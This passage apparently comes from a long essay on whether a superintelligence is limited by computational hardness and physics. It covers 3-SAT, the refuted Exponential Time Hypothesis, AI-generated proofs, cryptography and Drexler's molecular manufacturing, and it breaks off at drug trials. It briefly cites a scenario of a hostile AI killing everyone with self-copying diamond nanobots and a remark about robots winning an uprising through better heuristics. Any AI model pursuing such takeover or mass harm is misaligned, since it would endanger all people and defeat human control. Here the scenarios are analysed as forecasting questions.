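Genewein and colleagues projected that effective computing would grow ten-billion-fold over a decade. That growth would raise the last figure from 76 to 109. Using all the operations that the universe could have performed under Lloyd's limit would raise it to 398.

The third row shows roughly the worst-case performance of the best 3-SAT methods people had found before 2026. Switching from plain search to one of these methods adds 121 variables, far more than the faster computer does. Intelligence therefore helps most by finding better methods, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

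### From hard problems to weak machines

Some critics of AI forecasts infer from this that no superintelligence could be very powerful. The writer Gwern reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before attacking it. They argue that most of the tasks that matter are in hard classes such as NP, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. This brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run, so AI will change little.

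Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, pointed out that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate. He applied the same reasoning to designing minds. He calculated that if a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. But this assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can design only a mind of intelligence 1, and in his example the team has just designed one of intelligence 2. Correcting this means the AI could design a successor of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. Each later generation would improve by less, and intelligence would level off at 4. This would still not be an intelligence explosion, and a follow-up post by Naam reports the same kind of levelling off. However, the limit of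 4 assumes that the machines never get more computing power.

Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten made a more careful argument, writing for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than thirty years, the computing power behind chess programs grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet their Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, rose in a straight line. Felten suggested that designing better machines might follow the same pattern. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as *T* log *T* over a time *T*, barely faster than a straight line. He found this pattern very plausible and argued that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

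The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent wins about 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A linear rise in Elo rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A program that gained 1,000 points would beat its earlier version about 316 times for every loss. Chess programs passed the human world champion through this same linear rise. Felten's point is stronger for health, his other example, because people care directly about years of life.

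### Ways round a hard problem

Gwern denies nearly every step of the argument, starting with the claim that the important tasks are hard. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, is as hard as anything in NP, but researchers have found the shortest tour for one set of 85,900 cities. Programs for satisfiability routinely handle planning problems with millions of variables, compared with 197 in the table. They can do this because practical problems have structure they can exploit.

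An approximate answer is also often good enough. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, a gap few delivery firms would pay much to close.

A result from October 2026 limits this reply. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this result makes many optimisation problems hard even to approximate well. One of them is Max Cut, the task of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard technique guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee more. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so a program may still do much better on the networks people have in practice.

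Machines may outperform people even at tasks that have been proved hard. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, and so people will always have work. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the sense Myhrvold had in mind, yet machines now beat everyone at both. Mathematicians have proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time in the worst case, but a machine can beat a person without playing perfectly. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about a robot uprising, in which the robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly, only to have better rules of thumb than ours.

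A small advantage can also decide a contest. A player who wins 64 per cent of single games would win a 101-game match, with no draws, more than 99 per cent of the time. An AI slightly better than its rivals at bidding for contracts or finding software flaws might likewise win most of the contracts or find most of the flaws. This argument applies where the rewards depend on beating somebody. It doesn't apply where someone needs one exact answer, such as the key to a cipher, because a key that is nearly right is useless.

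### Hardness as a principle of physics

Aaronson's 2005 essay *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* proposes treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on signals faster than light. On this view, no physical device can solve these problems efficiently, even if it works by some process other than a computer's step-by-step search. If a new theory of physics implied that a device could, this would count against the theory, just as it counts against an engine design if it implies that the engine would run forever without fuel.

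Soap films are an old candidate for such a device. The idea is that a film stretched between pegs, which shrinks to reduce its energy, will solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network that joins them. Aaronson tried this with glass plates and soapy water. With three or four pegs the film usually found the shortest network, but with more pegs it failed more often. When it failed, it had settled into a shape that no small change could shorten, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill.

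Quantum computers are much better candidates, but they don't try every answer at once. To search *N* possibilities without using any structure in the problem, a quantum computer needs about √*N* steps, and researchers have proved that it cannot do fundamentally better. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, the computer in the example could handle 152 variables instead of 76, and a million times more computing would add 40. In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge sets of random bits. Most experts had already doubted that these speed-ups existed.

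Comparing P ≠ NP to the second law of thermodynamics is useful, but the evidence for P ≠ NP is weaker. Engineers test the second law whenever they run an engine, while the case for P ≠ NP rests largely on decades of failure to find a fast method for NP-complete problems. In the autumn of 2026, AI showed how misleading that kind of evidence can be.

### Proofs and algorithms from AI

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, the number of primes up to *n* would typically differ from its expected value by around √*n*. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes differs from that expected value by hardly more.

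The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. Lean gives an AI an outside check on its reasoning, as the torsion balance did for Cavendish, but at a computer's speed. This speed helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, and it is one reason that progress is weak evidence about fields where an experiment takes years.

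Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight (such as length) that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm takes linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method without random choices took slightly more than linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as writing that the AI model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the result.

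The problem had been open for decades, but the practical gain is tiny because the old method already ran in close to linear time. Any further speedup is limited to a constant factor, since every method must at least read the whole network, which takes linear time.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. Better methods might lower *c*, as they had before, but never to zero. Computer scientists derived hundreds of other limits from the hypothesis, all of which depended on its being true.

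The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that takes about 2^(*Cn* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, where *C* is a constant, and Anthropic published its own soon afterwards. As *n* grows, log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every fixed positive *c*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and that two researchers quickly wrote simpler versions. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively.

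Nobody will use the new methods to solve a real problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before they beat the older ones. Even after improvements to Anthropic's method, a formula with as many clauses as variables must have about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. That is more than 10¹²⁶, while Lloyd's estimate for the memory of the universe is 10⁹⁰ bits. For formulas in general, the estimated number of variables needed has more than two billion digits. Majdoddin also proved that no method with the same basic grid structure could beat the older ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so adjusting the constants will not make it practical.

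The refutation also applies to fewer problems than one might expect. According to Computational Complexity, it gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty with problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. A natural way to express "connected" takes around *n* log *n* variables, which cancels the gain.

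Most of the limits derived from the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends returning to a conjecture Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. An equivalent form of the conjecture is that no method solves 3-SAT in only 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above zero. The exponent in the new algorithms grows more slowly than *n* but faster than *n*^0.99, so they don't contradict this conjecture.

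One exception is Cluster Editing, the task of turning a network into separate groups, with every member of a group linked to every other, by adding or removing at most *k* links. Researchers had conjectured that some method takes a number of steps that grows less than exponentially with *k*. Others then refuted this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which for years was a reason to think that looking for such a method was pointless. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now shows that one exists.

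### Proved limits and conjectured ones

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjectured lower bound, an unproved claim that every possible method takes at least a certain number of steps. Two other conjectured lower bounds were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and experts believed that no method could substantially beat *n*² steps. An Anthropic result reduced this to *n*^1.9992. Anthropic also reduced the long-standing *n*³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network to *n*^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers. These improvements are small. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM method would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even with no extra overheads.

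Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing all three conjectures, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find better methods, though he acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason: if one NP-complete problem had a fast method, every problem in NP would have one. He wished for similar support for the other conjectures but doubted this was possible, and later events suggest he was right to treat them differently from P ≠ NP.

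A proved lower bound limits even a superintelligence, but only under the proof's assumptions. For example, eight cards can be in 40,320 different orders. Each comparison of two cards can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, and 15 halvings are not quite enough to leave only one. Any method that sorts by comparing cards therefore needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. A superintelligence could avoid this limit by reading the number on each card and putting the card straight into the right slot. A forecaster should check whether the proof's assumptions apply to the task.

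AI is now proving lower bounds on computation as well as disproving conjectured ones. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers have sought the lowest possible exponent since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, so there is less room for faster algorithms than they expected. OpenAI and Anthropic also each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which researchers had long considered a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself.

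| Statement about what every method must do | Status in early December 2026 | What a superintelligence might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to decide halting for at least one program | Proved | Decide halting for particular programs |
| Use at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons to sort *n* items by comparison | Proved | Sort without comparisons |
| Multiply matrices with an exponent of at least 9/4 | Proved | Reduce overheads, or exploit special matrices |
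| Take about *n*² steps for 3SUM | Disproved | Improve further, by an unknown amount |
| Take 2^(*cn*) steps for 3-SAT, for some fixed *c* | Disproved | Find a version that works at practical sizes |
| Take more than 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for 3-SAT | Conjectured | Find a much faster method, if one exists |
| Take more than any fixed power of *n* for 3-SAT (P ≠ NP) | Conjectured | Solve every NP problem fast, if the conjecture is false |

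Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and raised it to 96 after the algebraic proofs. Such small changes seem reasonable, because the new methods for 3-SAT are still far slower than any fixed power of *n* and so do not contradict P ≠ NP. They mainly weaken the argument that a better method would have been found by now if one existed.

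### Ciphers

Most encryption depends on conjectured lower bounds. RSA, a standard in online finance, works because multiplying two large primes is easy while recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, since anyone can quickly check a proposed pair of factors.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that bank transactions and nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP. But that depends on the answer. A proof that P = NP would threaten most ciphers if it came with a method fast enough for keys of ordinary size. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't break any ciphers, but it wouldn't show that they are safe, because factoring could still be easy and a cipher must be hard to break for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. Gwern points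 out that typical cases are often easier than the worst one, which is a problem for cipher designers.

If trying every key is the best attack, exponential growth favours the defender. Adding 20 bits to a key cancels a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. To try every 256-bit key, a room-temperature computer that erased just one bit per key would need more energy than the Sun will ever emit. The danger is that someone will find a faster attack.

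In late November 2026 Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back at least one major result in this area. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed to The Record that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027.

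That switch is sensible, partly because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption. But the post-quantum standards also rely on problems that nobody has proved hard. According to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Anthropic had reported theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography earlier the same week, although the joint statement said the weaknesses it announced did not affect the US standards.

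The one-time pad is a cipher that has been proven secure. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every message of that length is then equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the right one. The sender and receiver must first share a key as long as all their future messages combined, which makes the pad impractical for most of the internet, and they must keep that key secret. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has often got round strong ciphers by stealing keys, tampering with hardware in the post and planting flaws in software.

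## Machines that build things atom by atom

A machine, unlike a proof, takes tools to build, and making those tools may require others that nobody has yet. Molecular manufacturing is the best-developed attempt to work out from physics a technology that we lack the tools to build. In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that machines smaller than a cell could build products by bonding molecules together at chosen places, so that a designer could specify the position of every atom. The idea tests premise 2, that someone with the right knowledge can build whatever physics permits, because people have designed such machines in some detail but cannot make them.

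### Drexler's factory

Chemists usually mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler wanted a machine to hold a reactive molecule, carry it to one spot on a workpiece and press until a bond formed. This is called mechanosynthesis. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, Drexler (1991) assembled the tools for analysing moving parts a few nanometres across, then used them to design computers and factories. The thesis became a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), which covers physical principles, then components and systems, and finally how people might develop the technology.

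Drexler chose diamond and similarly stiff materials for the parts to limit how far heat makes them move. If a tool's mounting has stiffness *k*s, the tool's average squared displacement in any one direction is *kT*/*k*s, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool typically strays by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. If the possible targets are 0.25 nanometres apart, the tool hits the wrong one when it strays by more than half that distance. The chance of finding it that far off is about one in a billion. Doubling the stiffness cuts the chance to about four in a billion billion, though this simplified calculation leaves out the chemistry.

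*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the smallest assembler in Drexler's book. It has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fits in a cube a tenth of a micrometre across. It could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, while Drexler expected mature systems to make only one in 10¹⁵. If each operation adds one atom, building a copy takes 20 million operations. Even at one error in 10⁸, a copy would have 0.2 errors on average, so about four copies in five would be perfect.

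Drexler also calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device placing one atom per reaction would need 1.6 trillion years to build it. Finishing in an hour would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices, but if each were as small as that assembler, they would fill only 14 cubic centimetres. The factory could therefore fit on a desk, provided that machines could make more machines in vast numbers. Freitas and Merkle explain that in Drexler's factory design, specialised devices together make all the parts of another factory, though no single device can copy itself.

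### Exploratory engineering

Since Drexler could not test these machines, he relied on exploratory engineering. An engineer working this way uses only physics that experimenters have already tested. The engineer chooses parts that are easy to analyse, even if others might work better, which is another reason to prefer rigid gears and bearings to flexible, protein-like parts. The engineer then adds wide margins, because without a prototype to reveal faults, the design has to work even if the calculations are well off. The engineer claims only that a machine of this kind could exist and perform at least as well as estimated. A better design may be possible, and the engineer does not predict when such a machine could be built.

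This method has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an analysis of space travel by rocket. In his equation, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. Such a rocket is hard to build but physically possible. The first satellite was launched 54 years later, and nobody could have worked out that delay from the equation.

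Drexler's case is harder because a factory depends on many chemical reactions, and margins protect only against problems the designer has considered. For example, stiffness keeps a tool from drifting to the wrong atom but does not ensure that the right bond breaks when the tool pulls away. Drexler himself said that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", as quoted in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

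### What living cells prove

Every living cell contains molecular machines that build things. Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, cites life as "empirical proof" that such machines work. The best example is the ribosome, which reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. In bacteria, it adds up to about 20 amino acids a second and makes roughly one mistake in several thousand. The bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that these can assemble themselves in a test tube. Existing ribosomes make those proteins, so molecular machines can help build more molecular machines despite constant jostling from heat.

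Cells also achieve very low error rates with imperfect parts. When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes check and repair the new strand, leaving about one lasting error per billion letters. That is ten times better than Drexler's smallest assembler would need.

Ribosomes work in water, where random motion brings them their parts. They link about twenty kinds of amino acid into a flexible chain, which then folds by itself. No known organism assembles diamond in a vacuum. The fastest enzymes carry out about a million reactions a second, but they act on small molecules that drift in and out, not at chosen places on a growing structure. Biology therefore shows that programmable construction and self-copying machines are possible, but it does not show that dry, stiff machinery could work. Evolution's failure to produce such machinery is weak evidence that it cannot work, because there may have been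 no route to it through small changes that each helped an organism survive.

### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their exchange of letters.

Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom near a reaction. He said that these fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms together. Smalley answered that larger building blocks have more atoms to control and so would need even more fingers. Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a different design,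 but part of the stickiness problem remains, because a tool must bond to its cargo and later release it.

Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, and Smalley objected that enzymes need water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in it. He thought this ruled out silicon crystals, steel and most other key materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he added that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The water objection was Smalley's weakest argument, since making semiconductors from vapour was already a large industry.

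Smalley also asked how a tiny robot would notice damage and correct its mistakes. Drexler treated this as a problem of factory design, to be solved with computers, spare parts and redundancy. His answer is reasonable in principle, but it makes the first factory more complicated to build.

Smalley made his best objection in his final letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Many atoms move during a reaction, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. Drexler had already written that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or choose a different target. Smalley doubted that reliable reactions would ever amount to more than "a very, very short list".

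Neither man could settle this by argument. Drexler needed only enough reactions to build useful parts, and Smalley had not shown that there were too few. But Drexler could not point to a working set of reactions, and his claim that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny did not make up for that. Smalley concluded, without justification, that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy was an implicit admission that the idea could not work.

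### The 2006 review

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. A 2003 law directed the National Research Council, which advises the US government, to examine whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The council's committee decided to consider more ambitious systems as well, including Drexler's.

The committee acknowledged that the arguments for these systems used accepted science. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency, or the best line of research. Some of the structures might be easy to build, but only with tools that "do not yet exist". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

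This was a fair judgement of the evidence in 2006. It left open the possibility of such machines but raised doubts about whether Drexler's margins were wide enough. A ten-million-fold margin on the error rate is reassuring only if the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than that, and very few experiments existed to check it.

### Ten months with diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated what happened when people tried to build the tools. The title refers to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a hostile AI kills everyone with tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky apparently invented the phrase, but titotal found a real research programme on such materials. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were its chief figures. In the early 2000s their group planned to achieve mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel production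 by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Most of the group's work was simulation. One study simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulations, two tools that met could fuse or strip hydrogen from each other, and the carbon often came away with the tool when it pulled back. A version of the tool containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Because the simulations disagreed so much, only experiments could show whether the tool worked.

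Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the idea, agreed to try. His team's project began in 2008, and after ten months of work on diamond it had only a few poor images of the surface. Imaging individual atoms requires a microscope tip with the right atoms at its end. On silicon, pressing a damaged tip into the surface or applying a voltage pulse can restore it. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The simulations of carbon tools had not predicted this problem. The team then moved to silicon and operated a mechanical switch made of surface atoms.

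titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if it was possible at all. Earlier enthusiasts had made much bolder guesses, including Yudkowsky's in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a scanning microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

### What laboratories can place now

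titotal called this line of research "fairly dead", but Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of new experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. They work on silicon, not diamond. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, explain the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp tip, and experimenters seldom know exactly how its atoms are arranged. The company replaced the tip with a small, flat piece of silicon and stood tall molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a probe that produces an image of the flat silicon. It is also a tool, with a reactive pair of carbon atoms at its end under a protective iodine atom. The experimenters remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the molecule with its target, switch the voltage off, and then push the two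 sides together and pull them apart.

The team first used these tools to remove single hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon and extended some into four-atom chains (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon and redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

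| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
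| Extend the other pair in the same way | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results support Drexler's reply to Smalley's best objection. Placing carbon worked about half the time on bare silicon, but 93 per cent of the time when the experimenters covered the surface with hydrogen and exposed only the two silicon atoms where the carbon should go. Replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs produced a tool that removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind. Drexler had suggested changes like these in 2003.

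The results also show that calculated bond strengths were not enough to predict what the tool would do. The company estimated that carbon bonds very slightly less strongly to silicon than to germanium, a difference that by itself would have tended to make the tool take its carbon back. But on the prepared surface, the tool nearly always left the carbon in place.

The list of reactions is still short, and the structures are tiny. The largest carbon pattern is an X shape made of 18 atoms, and the four-carbon chains only begin to rise from the surface. All of this work comes from one company that hopes to sell the technology and does not publish the underlying data. Replication by another laboratory would make the evidence much stronger.

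The error rates are also far higher than Drexler's. Across the four operations by Cowie and colleagues, 24 of 351 attempts failed, or about one in 15. At that rate, a sequence of ten steps would be flawless only about half the time. The smallest assembler needs millions of steps, with at most one error in 100 million. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Demonstrating a rate below one in 100 million would take about 300 million flawless attempts, or 570 years at one a minute. Experimenters don't need such low error rates if they can correct errors as cells do, and Blue and colleagues removed a silicon atom that had come loose by mistake.

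Much faster methods will be necessary in any case. Cowie and colleagues rescanned the surface after every 50-picometre change in how closely the two sides approached, so each transfer probably took minutes. In an older, much faster method, a microscope tip removes hydrogen atoms from silicon with an electric current, and a gas then reacts at the exposed places. Researchers use this method to put single phosphorus atoms into experimental quantum devices. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) report in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that it works at about 100 atoms a second and places the added atoms within one atomic spacing of their targets. It also has a mode that is ten times faster but loses atomic precision.

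Drexler's devices would be 10,000 times faster than the precise mode and would build solid objects rather than patterns on a surface. Schofield and colleagues want to raise speed by several orders of magnitude with arrays of small tips, starting with perhaps four or nine. They remark that the basic design of these microscopes has barely changed since 1982, so there may be plenty of room for improvement.

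### What AI has changed

In his letters to Smalley, Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in water. Engineers could use them to build machines that have limited control over where reactions happen, then use those machines to make better ones. AI has helped most with the beginning of this route. For decades, nobody could reliably predict how a chain of amino acids would fold. AI systems now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well, and designers can often start from a shape they want and find a chain that folds into it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was for work on both problems.

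DNA is another useful building material, because designers can choose sequences that make strands fold into boxes, tubes and simple moving devices. But *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that poor stability and the difficulty of large-scale production still limit its use. Proteins and DNA are also much softer than diamond. titotal raises two questions that better protein design alone does not answer: why a wobbly biological robot would hold a dry chemical tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and how it would stop two such tools from sticking together.

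AI can also search for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its GNoME system predicted to be stable. The National Research Council's warning still applies, because predicting that a crystal is stable does not show how to make it. Laboratories where software plans experiments and robots carry them out could help find ways to make these crystals. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) counts such laboratories and AI protein design among the foundations that now exist, but still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

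The most relevant advance for the microscope route is automation. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, which could spare experimenters a very slow job. *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮* (高, 2026) reports that a panel of Chinese researchers expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error. One of them, the Nanjing University physicist Song Fengqi, said that a wave of industrial development might come within ten years. But his examples include less damaging ways to process chips and films one atom thick, which are much easier targets than a factory that can copy itself.

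### The product and the path

A nanofactory could be physically possible even if there is no way to get to one from present tools. A commenter on titotal's post put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80 per cent, or 95 per cent if it could use any material. titotal put the chance for the diamond-like version at no more than 10 per cent, since a single unworkable step could ruin the whole process, but was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible. Both thought that if the nanofactory is possible, a galactic civilisation of superintelligences would almost certainly manage to build it within a million years.

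They disagreed much more about the path. The reader gave a million superintelligences, with people to act as their hands, about an even chance of building a powerful nanofactory within a few years, but admitted that these numbers were guesses. titotal expected experiments to slow the superintelligences down, because people in laboratories work at human speed and a fully robotic laboratory would take years to build. Both were asking the right question, which is how many rounds of making, testing and redesigning a tool a superintelligence would need. The redesign of the company's tool suggests that some rounds can bring large improvements, though Moriarty's ten months with diamond suggest that others can bring none.

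There is now fairly good evidence that a nanofactory is possible, if the term covers any programmable machinery that builds with atomic precision. The evidence is much weaker for Drexler's fast, diamond-like version, and weaker still for a way to build one. Chemists make the Ottawa company's tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool molecule transfers its carbon only once. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to build a tool that itself places atoms. A factory would need that step to make its own replacement tools or another factory.

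## New medicines and treatments for ageing

Drug companies already have the tools that molecular manufacturing lacks, and chemists can make most of the molecules they want to test. Finding out what a molecule does inside a person is slow, because bodies don't heal, sicken or age any faster when researchers think faster. Medicine therefore tests premise 3, that enough intelligence, time and resources will supply the knowledge, by showing how many slow experiments reasoning can replace.

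### From a target to an approved drug

A drug programme usually starts with a target, typically a protein that researchers suspect of driving a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that blocks or boosts the target, then refine it into a candidate worth testing in people. Getting from target to candidate normally takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Safety tests in animals come next, followed by three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) collects these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides at the end whether to approve the drug.

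| Phase | Participants | What the trial tests | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
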